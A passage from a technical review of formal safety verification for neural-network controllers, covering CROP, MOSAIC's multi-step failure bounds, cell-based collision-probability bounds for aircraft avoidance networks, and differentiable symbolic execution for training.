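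These experiments compared CROP with the collision penalty, Lagrangian PPO and two other methods, RCPO and P3O, which also derive penalties from a collision cost. With fixed obstacles, CROP reduced collisions more slowly at first because it had to collide to collect its rules. By the end of training, it reached more goals than the others, and its sampled unsafe share was 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points lower. With moving obstacles, its unsafe share was 0.3 to 2.0 points lower.

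The thesis wrongly converts these differences into collisions. It multiplies a difference of 4.5 percentage points by 10,000 random states for each of three rules, and presents the result as 1,350 fewer collisions on average. The result is actually 1,350 fewer sampled inputs for which the network would choose the forbidden action. No robot drove in those states, and sampling twice as many would double the figure. The methods had similar numbers of actual collisions at the end of training with fixed obstacles.

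With fixed obstacles, a formal check of the best network from each method gave mean unsafe shares of 1.01% for CROP, 1.08% for Lagrangian PPO, about 1.1% for P3O, 1.14% for RCPO and 2.93% for the collision penalty. CROP's lead over Lagrangian PPO, P3O and RCPO is at most 0.13 percentage points, and there are no spreads to judge it by. For the rule about turning right, CROP did worse than those three, at 1.81% against 0.5% to 0.82%. Marzari found that the Lagrangian controller stayed in place under this rule, which is safe but reaches no goals.

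All these shares are far smaller than those of 2023, which were typically between a quarter and a half. Better training may have contributed, but the thesis also uses narrower regions for the hand-written rules, chosen after inspecting the regions CROP had collected. An unsafe share depends on the region as much as on the controller, so shares can be meaningfully compared only when the regions are the same.

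In the unfamiliar room, CROP reached 8.8 goals, against 4.0 for Lagrangian PPO, 4.9 for RCPO and 6.3 for P3O. All four had mean costs between 1.8 and 2.3, with overlapping spreads, so the clearest result is that CROP reached more goals with a similar number of collisions. It also had the best balance of reward and cost on three standard simulated tasks, two that require a ball and a car, respectively, to run safely and one that requires a two-legged runner to keep to a speed limit. On a real TurtleBot3, the Lagrangian controller tended to take the shortest path and clip the corners of obstacles, while CROP's took longer routes around them. Collecting the rules and sampling the states added at most 30% to the training time of plain PPO, about as much as training the extra networks that the competing methods need.

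The method needs inputs where a small change in the numbers corresponds to a small change in the robot's situation. Laser readings meet this requirement because a slightly lower reading means a slightly closer obstacle. Slightly changing the pixels of a camera image gives a noisy picture of the same scene, so Marzari leaves camera-based controllers to future work.

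## Pendulum and cart-pole controllers: bounding the probability of failure over several steps

An unsafe share describes only single decisions, not what happens after them. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the probability of failure over several steps. At each step, their algorithm, MOSAIC, passes boxes of states through the controller and then the dynamics, and tracks the probability of each branch. They tested it on two standard balancing tasks, a pendulum that a motor must hold upright and a pole on a moving cart.

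### Failure from a single starting state

MOSAIC needs a known, deterministic model of the dynamics, a function E(s, a) that gives the state after action a in state s. The controller is also deterministic, so without hardware faults each starting state would lead to exactly one run, which either fails or does not. A fault model adds randomness by listing, for each action, the sequences of actions that may actually happen within one time step and the probability of each sequence. For a motor that sometimes ignores a command, the list would include the empty sequence. In the experiments the actions are "sticky": an action happens once with probability 0.8 and twice with probability 0.2.

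Let P_k(s) be the probability of failure within k steps from state s, and let a = π(s) be the action the controller chooses there. Then

- P_k(s) = 1 if s is a failure state,
- P_k(s) = 0 if s is not a failure state and k = 0,
- P_k(s) = 0.8·P_{k−1}(E(s, a)) + 0.2·P_{k−1}(E(s, aa)) otherwise,

where E(s, aa) is the state after the action has happened twice.

The probability of failure is easy to compute for one starting state. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps produce at most 128 different runs, and computing them all takes at most 127 evaluations of the network. Repeating this for a fine grid of starting states would give a good picture of where the controller fails, but no guarantee about the infinitely many states between the grid points, which MOSAIC does extra work to cover.

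### Reducing the system to finitely many boxes

The algorithm starts with one or more boxes that cover all the starting states, and treats each box as follows:

1. Split the box into parts on which the controller always takes the same action.
2. Move each part through the dynamics with interval arithmetic, once for the single action and once for the repeated one.
3. Store the two resulting boxes as possible successors, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
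4. Return to step 1 with the new boxes. Stop at the horizon, or earlier on any branch whose box contains a failure state.

The first step splits boxes much as ProVe does. For each action, Bacci and Parker add a layer to the network whose output is negative where the controller chooses that action and positive where it doesn't. The algorithm repeatedly halves boxes along their longest side until the bounds determine the sign of that output. These bounds are tighter than plain intervals. When the input x of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, three straight lines enclose its output y: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

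As in ProVe, splitting stops at a precision limit. The guarantee holds only if the parts cover the whole box, so an implementation has to keep the parts that are still undecided at that limit, for instance by allowing both actions in them.

The second step loses some accuracy because the true set of next states is rarely a box. Take a cart with position p between 0 and 0.2 and speed v between 0 and 1, and let one push change the state to

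p' = p + 0.1v, v' = v + 0.1.

The interval rules give p' in [0, 0.3] and v' in [0.1, 1.1]. That box contains the state p' = 0.3, v' = 0.1, which the cart could reach only from p = 0.3 and v = 0, outside the original box. The true set of next states is a slanted parallelogram with two thirds of the box's area. If the push repeats, the algorithm applies the rules to this box and gets p in [0.01, 0.41] and v in [0.2, 1.2]. The new box keeps the states that follow from unreachable ones and adds more unreachable states.

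Together the boxes form a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with finitely many states in which the choice made in each state sets the probabilities of the next state. MOSAIC uses these choices to represent uncertainty about where in a box the real state is, rather than the usual decisions about how to act, because the controller has already made those. If the controller pushes left in one part of a box and right in another, the box has two choices, one for each part. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, computes the highest probability of failure that any sequence of choices can produce.

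### Why the maximum is an upper bound

The computation on boxes has the same form as the one on single states, with a maximum added. Let B_k be the bound for a box over k steps:

- B_k = 1 if the box contains any failure state,
- B_k = 0 if it contains none and k = 0,
- otherwise, B_k is the maximum over the parts of 0.8·B_{k−1}(box after one action) + 0.2·B_{k−1}(box after the repeated action).

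Bacci and Parker prove by induction on k that P_k(s) ≤ B_k for every state s in the box. With no steps left, a box counts as failing if it contains a failing state, so the bound holds. With k steps left, s lies in one of the box's parts. The controller takes that part's action in s, and the two possible next states lie inside the part's two successor boxes. By the induction hypothesis, the bounds for those boxes over k − 1 steps are at least as large as the true probabilities of failure from the next states. The weighted sum for this part is therefore at least P_k(s), and so is B_k, which is the maximum of these sums over all parts.

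Suppose that from states in the left half of a box, the pole falls if the push repeats, which has probability 0.2, and that from states in the right half it never falls. The bound for the box is the maximum, max(0.2, 0) = 0.2, which is exact for the states on the left and too high by 0.2 for those on the right. If the system starts at a uniformly random point in the box, the failure probability is only 0.1, but this average would not work as a guarantee because the real state may well be in the left half. Cutting the box down the middle gives two boxes with bounds 0.2 and 0, and their volume-weighted average is also 0.1.

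The bound gets looser over several steps because the algorithm takes a new maximum at each one. If every box has a risky half and a safe half like those above, and each real run passes through a risky half exactly once in seven steps, the true failure probability is 0.2 from every starting state. But the algorithm uses the risky half's failure probability at all seven steps, so its bound is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%.

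MOSAIC refines its model to tighten the bounds. It takes the starting boxes whose bound is above a user-chosen threshold, cuts them into smaller ones, and rebuilds everything that follows from them. It repeats this until every starting box has a bound below the threshold or is too small to cut further. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so a high upper bound after refinement may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the bound is loose. Bacci and Parker name lower bounds as future work for this reason.

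### Seven steps of balancing

They trained a controller for each task with deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates the value of every action and takes the best one. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 units. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with the sticky actions on so the controllers could learn to cope with them. The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and angular velocity, and fails when it tilts too far for the motor to recover it. The cart-pole has four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

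| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Boxes in the model | about 160,000, rising to 225,000 after 50 refinement steps | up to about 75,000 |
| Time on a four-core computer | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, the first model was enough to prove that the failure probability is zero over part of the starting region. The 50 refinement steps lowered the bounds in many other places and showed that more areas were safe. For the cart-pole, large parts of the starting region had bounds close to zero. Bacci and Parker also plot how much of the starting region has each bound. For any acceptable failure probability, the plot shows the volume of starting states guaranteed to meet it.

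These guarantees cover only seven steps, which is less than 1% of a full training episode. In the standard version of cart-pole, where a step lasts 0.02 seconds, seven steps take about 0.14 seconds. A pole that starts near upright can hardly fall in that time whatever the controller does, so a bound near zero is little evidence of how well the controller balances it. The results are more informative near the edge of the region from which recovery is possible, where one wrong or repeated push matters.

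A longer horizon takes much more computation because the number of boxes multiplies at each step. If each box splits into two parts and each part has two successors, one starting box leads to 4⁷ = 16,384 boxes after seven steps and more than a million after ten. MOSAIC saves some work by storing the regions it has examined in a search tree, so it doesn't analyse the network twice on the same states. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues still call scalability the main obstacle for all methods that look several steps ahead. They also list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, since worst-case methods either miss them or badly overestimate them. They note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to compare MOSAIC's bounds with those of other tools.

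### Controllers that choose at random

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the PPO of the previous section, train a controller that outputs a probability for each action and then samples an action from them. MOSAIC's first step fails on such a controller because every action is possible in every state and the probabilities change smoothly between states, so no split produces parts on which the controller behaves identically. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach by giving each action a range of probabilities on each region. This gives an interval MDP, in which the solver assumes the worst part of the region and the worst probabilities within the ranges.

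Suppose that in some region the controller pushes left with probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and right otherwise. Suppose also that the probability of a later failure is at most 0.5 after a left push and at most 0.1 after a right push. In the worst case the controller pushes left with probability 0.7, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the probability of pushing left ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the bound would be 0.46.

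The ranges come from mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. It represents each ReLU by linear constraints and a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. A solver can then find the exact maximum and minimum of each action's score over the region, whereas interval propagation gives looser bounds. The controller turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax doesn't fit into a linear program, so the method bounds the scores first and then uses those bounds to bound the probabilities. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and the others are at their minimum.

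Bounding the scores separately makes the probability bounds somewhat looser again. If the score for left ranges from 1 to 2 and the score for right from 0 to 1, the probability of left lies between 0.50 and 0.88. But if left always scores exactly 1 more than right, the true probability of left is 0.73 throughout the region. Separate ranges don't capture the link between the two scores, much as the interval rules don't capture a cancellation between two terms.

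The 2022 method also allows template polyhedra in place of boxes. These are regions bounded along a fixed list of directions, some of which can be slanted. In the cart example above, bounds on v and on p − 0.1v would describe the parallelogram of next states exactly.

The algorithm splits a region again whenever the range for some action is wider than a threshold φ, so a smaller φ gives tighter bounds and more regions. To decide where to cut, it runs the controller on 1,000 random states from the region and looks for the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, as measured by cross-entropy. The solver then computes sound ranges for the new regions, so an unlucky sample slows the algorithm but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

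Bacci and Parker tested the method on a bouncing ball, a cruise control and an inverted pendulum, with a limit of three hours per run. Building the regions and their probability ranges took most of the time, and solving the interval MDP took comparatively little. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their own method works for a network of any size, but the user must supply an MDP of the environment, whereas MOSAIC constructs one from continuous dynamics.

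### What training against the bound would take

Neither of Bacci and Parker's papers uses its bound in training. In both, the controller is finished before verification begins.

Using the bound as a penalty would require recomputing it whenever the weights change. Each update can move the borders between actions, which makes the stored results about the network unreliable and changes which boxes the system can reach. At 50 minutes per computation, recomputing the pendulum's bound once in each of the 6,000 training episodes would take about 208 days. Deep Q-learning normally updates the network far more often than once per episode.

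Besides being slow to compute, MOSAIC's bound gives training no useful gradient. The fault probabilities are fixed, a box either contains a failure state or does not, and the algorithm cuts boxes at midpoints that don't depend on the weights. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the result for every box, and therefore the bound, unchanged. When a result does change, the bound can jump. Training could therefore use the bound only as a score, the way the Verona group subtracted a sampled share from the reward. The 2022 version is more promising in this respect because its action probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so a bound built from them mostly would too. However, each gradient would still require solving many mixed-integer programs.

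### Controllers built to be checked

Later researchers reduced the computation needed for the first step by changing the controller. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into finitely many "decision units" before training and train the network on these units instead of on exact states. All the states in a unit then get the same action probabilities, and running the network once gives those probabilities exactly, so the network needs no bounds, whatever its size. Yang and colleagues build an MDP from the trained controller, limit the growth in the number of regions by reusing those that belong to the same units, and obtain two kinds of upper bound on the probability of being unsafe. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less computation, than the best earlier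 method. The training objective does not include the bound.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies a similar analysis to networks that generate a sequence one element at a time. It limits the number of branches differently, by dropping those whose probability falls below a threshold, and it bounds the resulting error. For a system with sticky actions, the same method would drop runs such as the one in which all seven actions repeat, which has a probability of about 0.001%.

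*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a failed check to correct the controller. Its controllers also take a single action in each cell of a fixed partition, and they are small lookup tables that a program can edit exactly. The algorithm, ReachECO, moves boxes of states forward through the dynamics until one could reach an unsafe state, then looks for a different action in that box. If no action helps, it goes back one step and looks for an earlier change that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Going back is necessary when, for example, a car near an obstacle is already moving too fast to brake in time, because the mistake happened before the car got close.

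The search must find a safe action for the current box and for every box that might follow, up to the step where the failure occurred. Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so the algorithm has to find a compatible set of changes. It leaves the controller unchanged in all other cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though it may end without a verdict, and they repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and driving. If the boxes stop spreading into new states, the safety certificate holds for an unlimited number of steps, compared with MOSAIC's seven. ReachECO does not compute probabilities, so it would have to treat a repeated push as possible at any step, and it could not certify a controller that fails only after an extremely unlikely series of faults.

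## Aircraft collision avoidance: bounding collision probability cell by cell

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of failure over 40 steps, compared with seven for Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC. The controllers in the 2021 paper advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The method divides all the states an encounter can pass through into cells and works backwards from the near miss, so the computation depends on the number of cells and not on the number of possible runs.

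### Why use a network instead of a table

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots, or steer uncrewed aircraft, in the last minute before a possible collision. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the system's designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier alert. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of the encounter to score every possible advisory in every state on a grid. In flight, the system looks up these scores and issues the advisory with the best one, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

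The resulting table for left and right turns takes hundreds of gigabytes, and still over 2 GB after downsampling by a factor of 180, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Older certified avionics have room for about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A network trained to reproduce the table's scores needs 2.4 MB, and in simulation it did better than the table on most measures. Ordinary compression was adequate for an early version of the climb and descend tables, so the vertical networks discussed below are more useful as test cases for verification than for saving memory.

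A network only approximates its table. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the 45 networks that verification researchers most often use. The five networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where no manoeuvre is necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of the states where the table calls for a turn.

Newer methods save memory without these errors. Boniol and colleagues stored the exact advisories of each table in 1.8 to 2.8 MB, as a graph of yes-or-no tests that shares its repeated parts. The graph omits the scores, which ACAS X needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, keep the network and add a small table of the states where it is wrong. The combination matches the original table at every grid point,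 but is not guaranteed to match it in between.

### The encounter model

The failure in these studies is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With this definition, researchers can treat each aircraft as a point. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues puts the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below 0.1.

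The 2021 study used VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the vertical version of ACAS X. Its state consists of the intruder's relative altitude h, the vertical speed v₀ of the pilot's own aircraft, the intruder's vertical speed v₁, the previous advisory, and the number of seconds τ until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The system can issue nine advisories, including "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary. Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 units each.

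One step lasts a second. If the two aircraft accelerate vertically at a₀ and a₁, then

h' = h + v₁ + a₁/2 − v₀ − a₀/2,

each speed changes by its acceleration, and τ falls by 1. The accelerations are random. The intruder's is −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot's aircraft responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which represents a short delay. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5 and at g/2 with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2 it accelerates downwards at g/3, as if the pilot had done the opposite of what the system advised.

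### Working backwards with the worst advisory

For each cell c, a network verifier called Reluval finds A(c), a set that contains every advisory the network gives anywhere in the cell. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and let N_i(c, a) be all the cells that the aircraft could be in a second later, given that combination and advisory a. The bound P(c) on the probability of an NMAC is then

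- P(c) = 1 if the cell overlaps the NMAC region, where τ = 0 and the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically,
- P(c) = 0 for the other cells at τ = 0,
- P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ_i p_i · (max of P(c′) over c′ in N_i(c, a)) otherwise.

The outer maximum takes the worst advisory the network might give in the cell, and the inner maximum takes the worst cell that each combination of accelerations might lead to. The bound is sound for the same reason as MOSAIC's.

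For example, suppose the previous advisory was to climb, the intruder flies level, and the network may either repeat the advisory or give "clear of conflict". The pilot's aircraft has three possible accelerations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst next cells after another climb advisory have bounds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, the probability-weighted sum is 0.033. If those after "clear of conflict" have bounds of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.20, the sum is 0.066. The cell's bound is the larger sum, 0.066, even if the network gives "clear of conflict" in only a thousandth of the cell.

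### Where to cut the cells

The program first splits cells, down to a minimum size, to separate the advisories, much as MOSAIC separates actions. To save time, it runs the network at the corners of a cell before calling the verifier. If two corners get different advisories, the cell needs splitting, and the corners indicate which variables to split along. Splitting this way reduced the time for the full problem from an estimated 16,000 seconds with equal cells to 656 seconds.

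These cuts do not reduce the uncertainty over the next cell. Suppose the cells are 50 feet tall and the aircraft approach each other by 10 feet every second. If their separation is in the cell from 500 to 550 feet, one second later it is between 490 and 540 feet, which overlaps the cell below. The recursion can therefore move the aircraft a whole cell closer every second, or 2,000 feet in 40 seconds, when they have actually moved only 400 feet closer. It then counts near misses that cannot happen. The extra movement is always less than one cell height per second, so smaller cells reduce it.

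Making every cell small would take a lot of computation, so the program splits only some cells further during the backward computation. It splits a cell if, for some combination of accelerations, the highest and lowest bounds among the possible next cells differ by more than a threshold. It can also split a cell if the choice of advisory changes the bound by more than a threshold. Katz and colleagues tested these rules on a smaller problem, in which the intruder always starts a step descending at 90 feet per second. The bounds below are the highest for any cell at τ = 40.

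| Cuts during the backward computation | Cells | Time | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Next-cell threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Next-cell threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Next-cell threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Both thresholds 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and aircraft model, so the true probability is at most 0.0268 in each. At least 97% of the bound in the top row is therefore overestimate, as is at least 93% of the 0.372 bound. Separating the advisories more finely at the end took four times as long and lowered the bound by only 0.0037. Dividing the whole space into cells of the minimum size would have required 236 million cells.

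### The full problem, and how loose the bound is

The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. From any state at τ = 40, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0605. The worst cell has both aircraft descending steeply, with the intruder about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the bound is 0.0473. It is 0.0462 if the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 60 feet per second, and 0.0437 if both aircraft are climbing at that rate.

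Katz and colleagues compared these bounds with two other estimates and reported the results only in plots. For the first estimate, they ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations of the network from each starting state they tested. For the second, they applied the backward computation to the original table, interpolating between its grid points. In level flight, the network's bound was at or above both estimates for every τ and stayed close to them. The region of states with a high probability of an NMAC was slightly larger under the bound than in the simulations.

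Only the comparison with the simulations isolates the bound's looseness, because both use the same network. The gap between the network's bound and the table's estimate also includes interpolation error and real differences between the network and the table. The simulations still measure the looseness only roughly. If the true probability were 0.04, an estimate from 1,000 runs would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The plots therefore support the conclusion that the bound is fairly tight, but they do not show whether, say, a tenth or a third of the 0.0473 is looseness. Katz and colleagues expect that more computation would lower the bound further.

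The bound of 0.0473 applies only to encounters in which the aircraft are already 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and it assumes a pilot who often accelerates the wrong way. Regulators usually judge these systems by the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Calculating that ratio would require a model of how often each kind of encounter occurs, as well as the probability of an NMAC without any advisories.

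The guarantee depends on the encounter model, which assumes a single intruder that does not react and whose accelerations are independent from one second to the next. It also assumes that the system knows the state exactly and that τ counts down steadily. The model ends at τ = 0, so the bound does not cover a near miss a few seconds later between aircraft that stay close together horizontally. The model also omits how the real ACAS X averages its scores over uncertain sensor readings and adjusts those scores in flight.

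### Changing the controller after a failed check

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already used cells to check whether an NMAC is possible at all. Starting from every cell at the largest τ, they worked forwards one second at a time, finding all the cells that any possible advisory and any acceleration within fixed limits could lead to. If the set of reachable cells stops changing without including an NMAC, the aircraft are safe for unlimited time.

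The vertical networks passed this check for an intruder in level flight when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the assumed value (12.2 feet per second squared for an ordinary climb) by up to 5 feet per second squared. When it could differ by up to 6, an NMAC became reachable. The check used 653,600 cells, and the verifier took 5.5 processor-hours to find their advisories. Like ReachECO, the method ignores probabilities, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to assume narrower limits than those used to build the table. For the same reason, it would be hard to allow for a pilot who sometimes accelerates the wrong way.

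The vertical networks failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot still following an earlier advisory to climb may pass above the intruder. The network may then reverse its advice, and this can happen repeatedly. Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost, which adjusts the network's scores in flight without changing its weights. They modeled this as a rule that the system keeps its previous advisory instead of reversing a second time. With this rule, no NMAC was reachable.

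Julian and Kochenderfer changed the horizontal networks differently. The original networks were safe if both aircraft kept exactly to the assumed turn rates, but even slightly wider limits made an NMAC reachable. They lowered the penalty for alerts in the decision process, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks were safe when turn rates were up to 0.2 degrees per second outside the assumed limits, but they alerted more often. The check still could not prove safety with position errors of 5%, or when the intruder was as fast as the pilot's aircraft.

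The repeated reversals are plausibly a real fault, but the horizontal failure may be partly or entirely due to a loose bound. Julian and Kochenderfer note that smaller cells might also have fixed it.

Neither change adds a penalty on estimated danger during training. People read the results of a finished check and decided what to change. The online cost changes the system around the network. Reducing the penalty for alerts changes the reward, and the new network learns to copy the new table without any term for reachable NMACs. Making changes after a finished check avoids running the check thousands of times during training, but a smaller alert penalty affects all encounters, including those that were already safe. A training penalty on estimated danger would not directly reward extra alerts in safe encounters.

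### Unsafe advisories over unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid following the aircraft step by step. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving facts about programs that control physical systems. They begin with an existing proof in it about vertical collision avoidance, which has two parts:

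- an invariant, which is a set of states free of collisions;
- a rule that lists the permitted advisories in each of these states, such that following the rule keeps the aircraft inside the invariant forever.

The remaining step is to check, one decision at a time, that the network gives only permitted advisories everywhere in the invariant. If it does, the proof of safety for unlimited time also applies to the network.

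The rule contains products and powers of the variables, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues enclose these terms between straight-line bounds, run an ordinary verifier, and then test each apparent violation against the exact formula to remove false alarms caused by the bounds. Without this last step, the proof of safety would have failed for one of the networks.

They checked eight VerticalCAS networks against an intruder in level flight. They proved that the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions containing violations. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb, the network switched to a steep descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advisories,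 which limits even the two safety proofs, and a partial search found violations for both of those networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

These results are consistent with the 2019 safety proof because the networks are different, with six hidden layers of 45 units, and the search covers every state in the invariant, including states that the network's earlier advisories might never lead to. The number of regions does not measure risk, since it does not account for their size or how often aircraft enter them.

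Another of their experiments shows that a controller can have unsafe actions but rarely crash. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and it flew 30,000 steps without crashing. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, but these lead to a crash only after specific sequences of gusts that almost never occur in random wind. A bound on this controller's failure probability under the same wind model could be close to zero.

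Teuber and colleagues did use the violations in training for a controller that makes one car follow another. About 3% of the controller's inputs led to unsafe actions. In further training, they added no penalty but started about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions to give the controller more practice there. After two rounds of this, the verifier proved the controller safe for unlimited time except at very small distances from the car in front, where an emergency brake could take over.

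## Programs with branches: a training loss that weights each path by its volume

A controller usually runs inside ordinary code. A thermostat program might ask a network whether to run the heater, then update the temperature with one formula if the heater is on and another if it is off. Such branches make training difficult because a tiny change in the network's weights can send the program down the other branch and change the outcome abruptly. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) introduces a method, DSE, that still provides a useful gradient. DSE passes boxes of states through the network and the code around it for many steps, much as MOSAIC does. When a box splits between two branches, DSE averages the results, weighting each by the share of the box that takes that branch, whereas MOSAIC keeps the worse result. Training can use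 the gradient of this average, but the average is not an upper bound on the danger.

### The worst case as a constraint

The programs are deterministic, so a starting state s fixes the whole run τ(s), up to a maximum number of steps. Each state has a score, Unsafe, which is 0 if the state is safe and positive otherwise. A run's score is the sum over its states. If θ stands for the network's weights, the worst-case loss is

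C(θ) = max over starting states s of Unsafe(τ(s)).

C(θ) measures how badly the worst run goes, however rare that run is, so it is not a probability. It is zero only if every run is safe.

The networks learn by imitation from examples of correct inputs and outputs, and the data loss Q(θ) measures their error on these examples. The goal is to minimise Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0. Yang and Chaudhuri turn the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier λ:

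max over λ ≥ 0 of the min over θ of Q(θ) + λ·C(θ).

This is a game between two players. One chooses θ to make the sum small, and the other raises λ, up to a fixed cap, for as long as the program is unsafe. In theory the first player may mix several networks at random, and at the end the algorithm keeps the network with the largest share of the mixture. The experiments seem to have been simpler, with λ effectively equal to 1, because the paper's appendix gives the loss in each training iteration as Q + C#, where C# is DSE's approximation of C.

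### Sampling paths through the program

C(θ) itself is a poor training objective because it can jump when θ changes, and because computing it means searching infinitely many starting states. DSE approximates it as follows:

1. Start with a box that covers all the starting states.
2. Pass the box through the networks and formulas with the interval rules.
3. At a branch, work out what share of the tested variable's interval meets each condition. Choose a branch at random with these probabilities, and keep only the part of the interval that takes it.
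4. Score each box along the path for how unsafe its states can be, and add up the scores.
5. Repeat for 50 paths and average the totals.

The average estimates

C#(θ) = Σ p(path) · U(path),

where the sum runs over all paths, p(path) is the product of the shares at the branches along the path, and U(path) is the path's total score. Sampling is necessary because the number of paths explodes. A loop that passes a two-way branch 20 times has 2²⁰ of them, about a million.

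Yang and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a short program. The input x lies between −5 and 5, and a network computes y from x. If y ≤ 1, the program sets z = x + 10, and otherwise it sets z = x − 5. The result is safe if z ≤ 1. Suppose the interval rules put y in [−2, 2].

| Path | Share of y's interval | Range of z | Worst excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | [5, 15] | 14 |
| y > 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | [−10, 0] | 0 |

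Taking the worst excess over the limit as the score gives C# = 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 0 = 10.5.

The true worst-case loss can be higher or lower than this. If the network gives y ≤ 1 at x = 5, then z reaches 15 and C is 14. If it gives y ≤ 1 only when x is negative, z stays below 10 and C is below 9. The box can't distinguish these cases because cutting the interval for y doesn't change the interval for x.

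Yang and Chaudhuri's code uses a different score from the worst excess. For a box entirely outside the safe set, the score is 1 plus the distance from the safe set to the nearest point of the box. For any other box, it is the share of the box that is unsafe. The nearest point of [5, 15] is 4 above the limit, so the score is 5 and C# is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. For an entirely unsafe box, this score is closer to a best case than a worst case, but it still falls to zero only when the whole box is safe. If the exact C# is zero, every path is safe, and so is the program.

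### Making a path safer, or less likely

Both p and U depend on θ, so the product rule splits the gradient in two:

∇C# = Σ p·∇U + Σ U·∇p.

The sum over p·∇U is already an average over paths, which DSE can estimate by sampling. The sum over U·∇p is not, because p no longer appears as a weight. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, however, one can rewrite it as an average too:

∇C# = E[∇U] + E[U·∇log p].

Following E[∇U] downhill makes what happens along a path safer, while following E[U·∇log p] downhill makes the program less likely to take a dangerous path. The REINFORCE estimator in reinforcement learning has only the second term, because its reward for a given sequence of states and actions does not depend on the weights.

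In the example, E[∇U] is zero because neither formula for z contains y, so changing the network cannot make z = x + 10 safer. The network can learn only by changing the probability of each path. If the interval for y shifts up by 0.1, to [−1.9, 2.1], the unsafe path's share falls from 0.75 to 2.9/4 = 0.725, and C# falls from 10.5 to 10.15. Training can keep raising y until its whole interval lies above 1 and only the safe path remains.

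If the unsafe branch assigned z = 10 − y instead, both terms would contribute. On that branch y lies in [−2, 1], so z lies in [9, 12] and the worst excess is 11. Raising the lower end of y's interval from −2 to −1.9 reduces the excess to 10.9 and the path's share from 0.75 to 0.744, which lowers C# from 8.25 to about 8.11.

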